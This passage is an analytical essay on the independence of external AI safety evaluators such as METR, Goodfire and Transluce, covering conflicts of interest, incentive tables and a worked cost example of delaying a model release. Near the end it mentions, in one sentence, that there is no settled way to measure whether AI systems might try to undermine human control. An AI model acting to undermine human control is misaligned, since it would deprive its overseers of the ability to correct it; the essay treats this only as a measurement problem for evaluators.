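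An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access. METR has worked with five large developers and could lose one of them over a harsh report. An auditor with five clients is in a similar position, except that METR would lose information instead of income. This comparison is an inference. A company that expelled METR after a critical report would also damage its own reputation.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, partly because it can't deal with this pressure. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are evaluating, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One person who worked on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors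 about competing interests from the previous four years.

An AI company's competitors can also have a stake in its assessors. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. OpenAI's programme has its own rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

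### How far the lesson from partnerships reaches

At AI developers, as at law firms, people who profit from finishing work quickly also influence how carefully others check it. The table compares their incentives. The entries on what each group gains are inferences from how that group earns its money.

| | Law-firm partner | Staff at an AI developer | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Share of the firm's profit | Salary and often shares | Salaries funded by donations |
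| What they gain from | Fees, profit or seniority | Growth in the company's value | Continued access and donors' trust |
| Power to stop a release | Can refuse to send the memo | Rests with the company's leaders | None, but can publish concerns |
| Who bears most of the harm from a mistake | Client | Users and the public | Users and the public |

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. Some METR staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify an accountant. He wrote this before Anthropic published the October terms, which removed the veto but did not give METR a bank supervisor's legal powers.

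A partner may bear more of the cost of checking than of the loss from a mistake, but a firm can fix that by changing its pay formula. By contrast, an engineer who owns shares in an AI developer bears the same tiny fraction of both. The larger gap is between the company, which pays for the checking, and people outside it, who bear some of the loss from a mistake.

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and one of its engineers owns $2 million of its shares. Delaying a release for more tests would cost the company $100 million and remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion.

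| | Cost of the delay | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $400 | $200 | −$200 |
| Company | $100 million | $50 million | −$50 million |
| Everyone, including the company | $100 million | $500 million | +$400 million |

No way of dividing the company's profit among its staff would make this delay worthwhile for the company. The delay would be worthwhile if the company expected to pay more than a fifth of the damage, or if customers or regulators imposed an equivalent penalty. So the liability view applies to AI developers more directly than the view about partner pay, at least for harms that courts can trace to a company that can afford to pay. Staff may also care about safety for its own sake.

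Professional duty carries over even less well, because AI researchers have no licence to lose and no agreed test to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, but even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model is safe.

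OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If developers copy each other's strongest terms, the new agreement should give Transluce access closer to METR's at Anthropic and let it publish results on internal-only models. If OpenAI keeps the present restrictions, that would fit the less hopeful prediction that companies copy the visible arrangement but omit the parts that make it useful.
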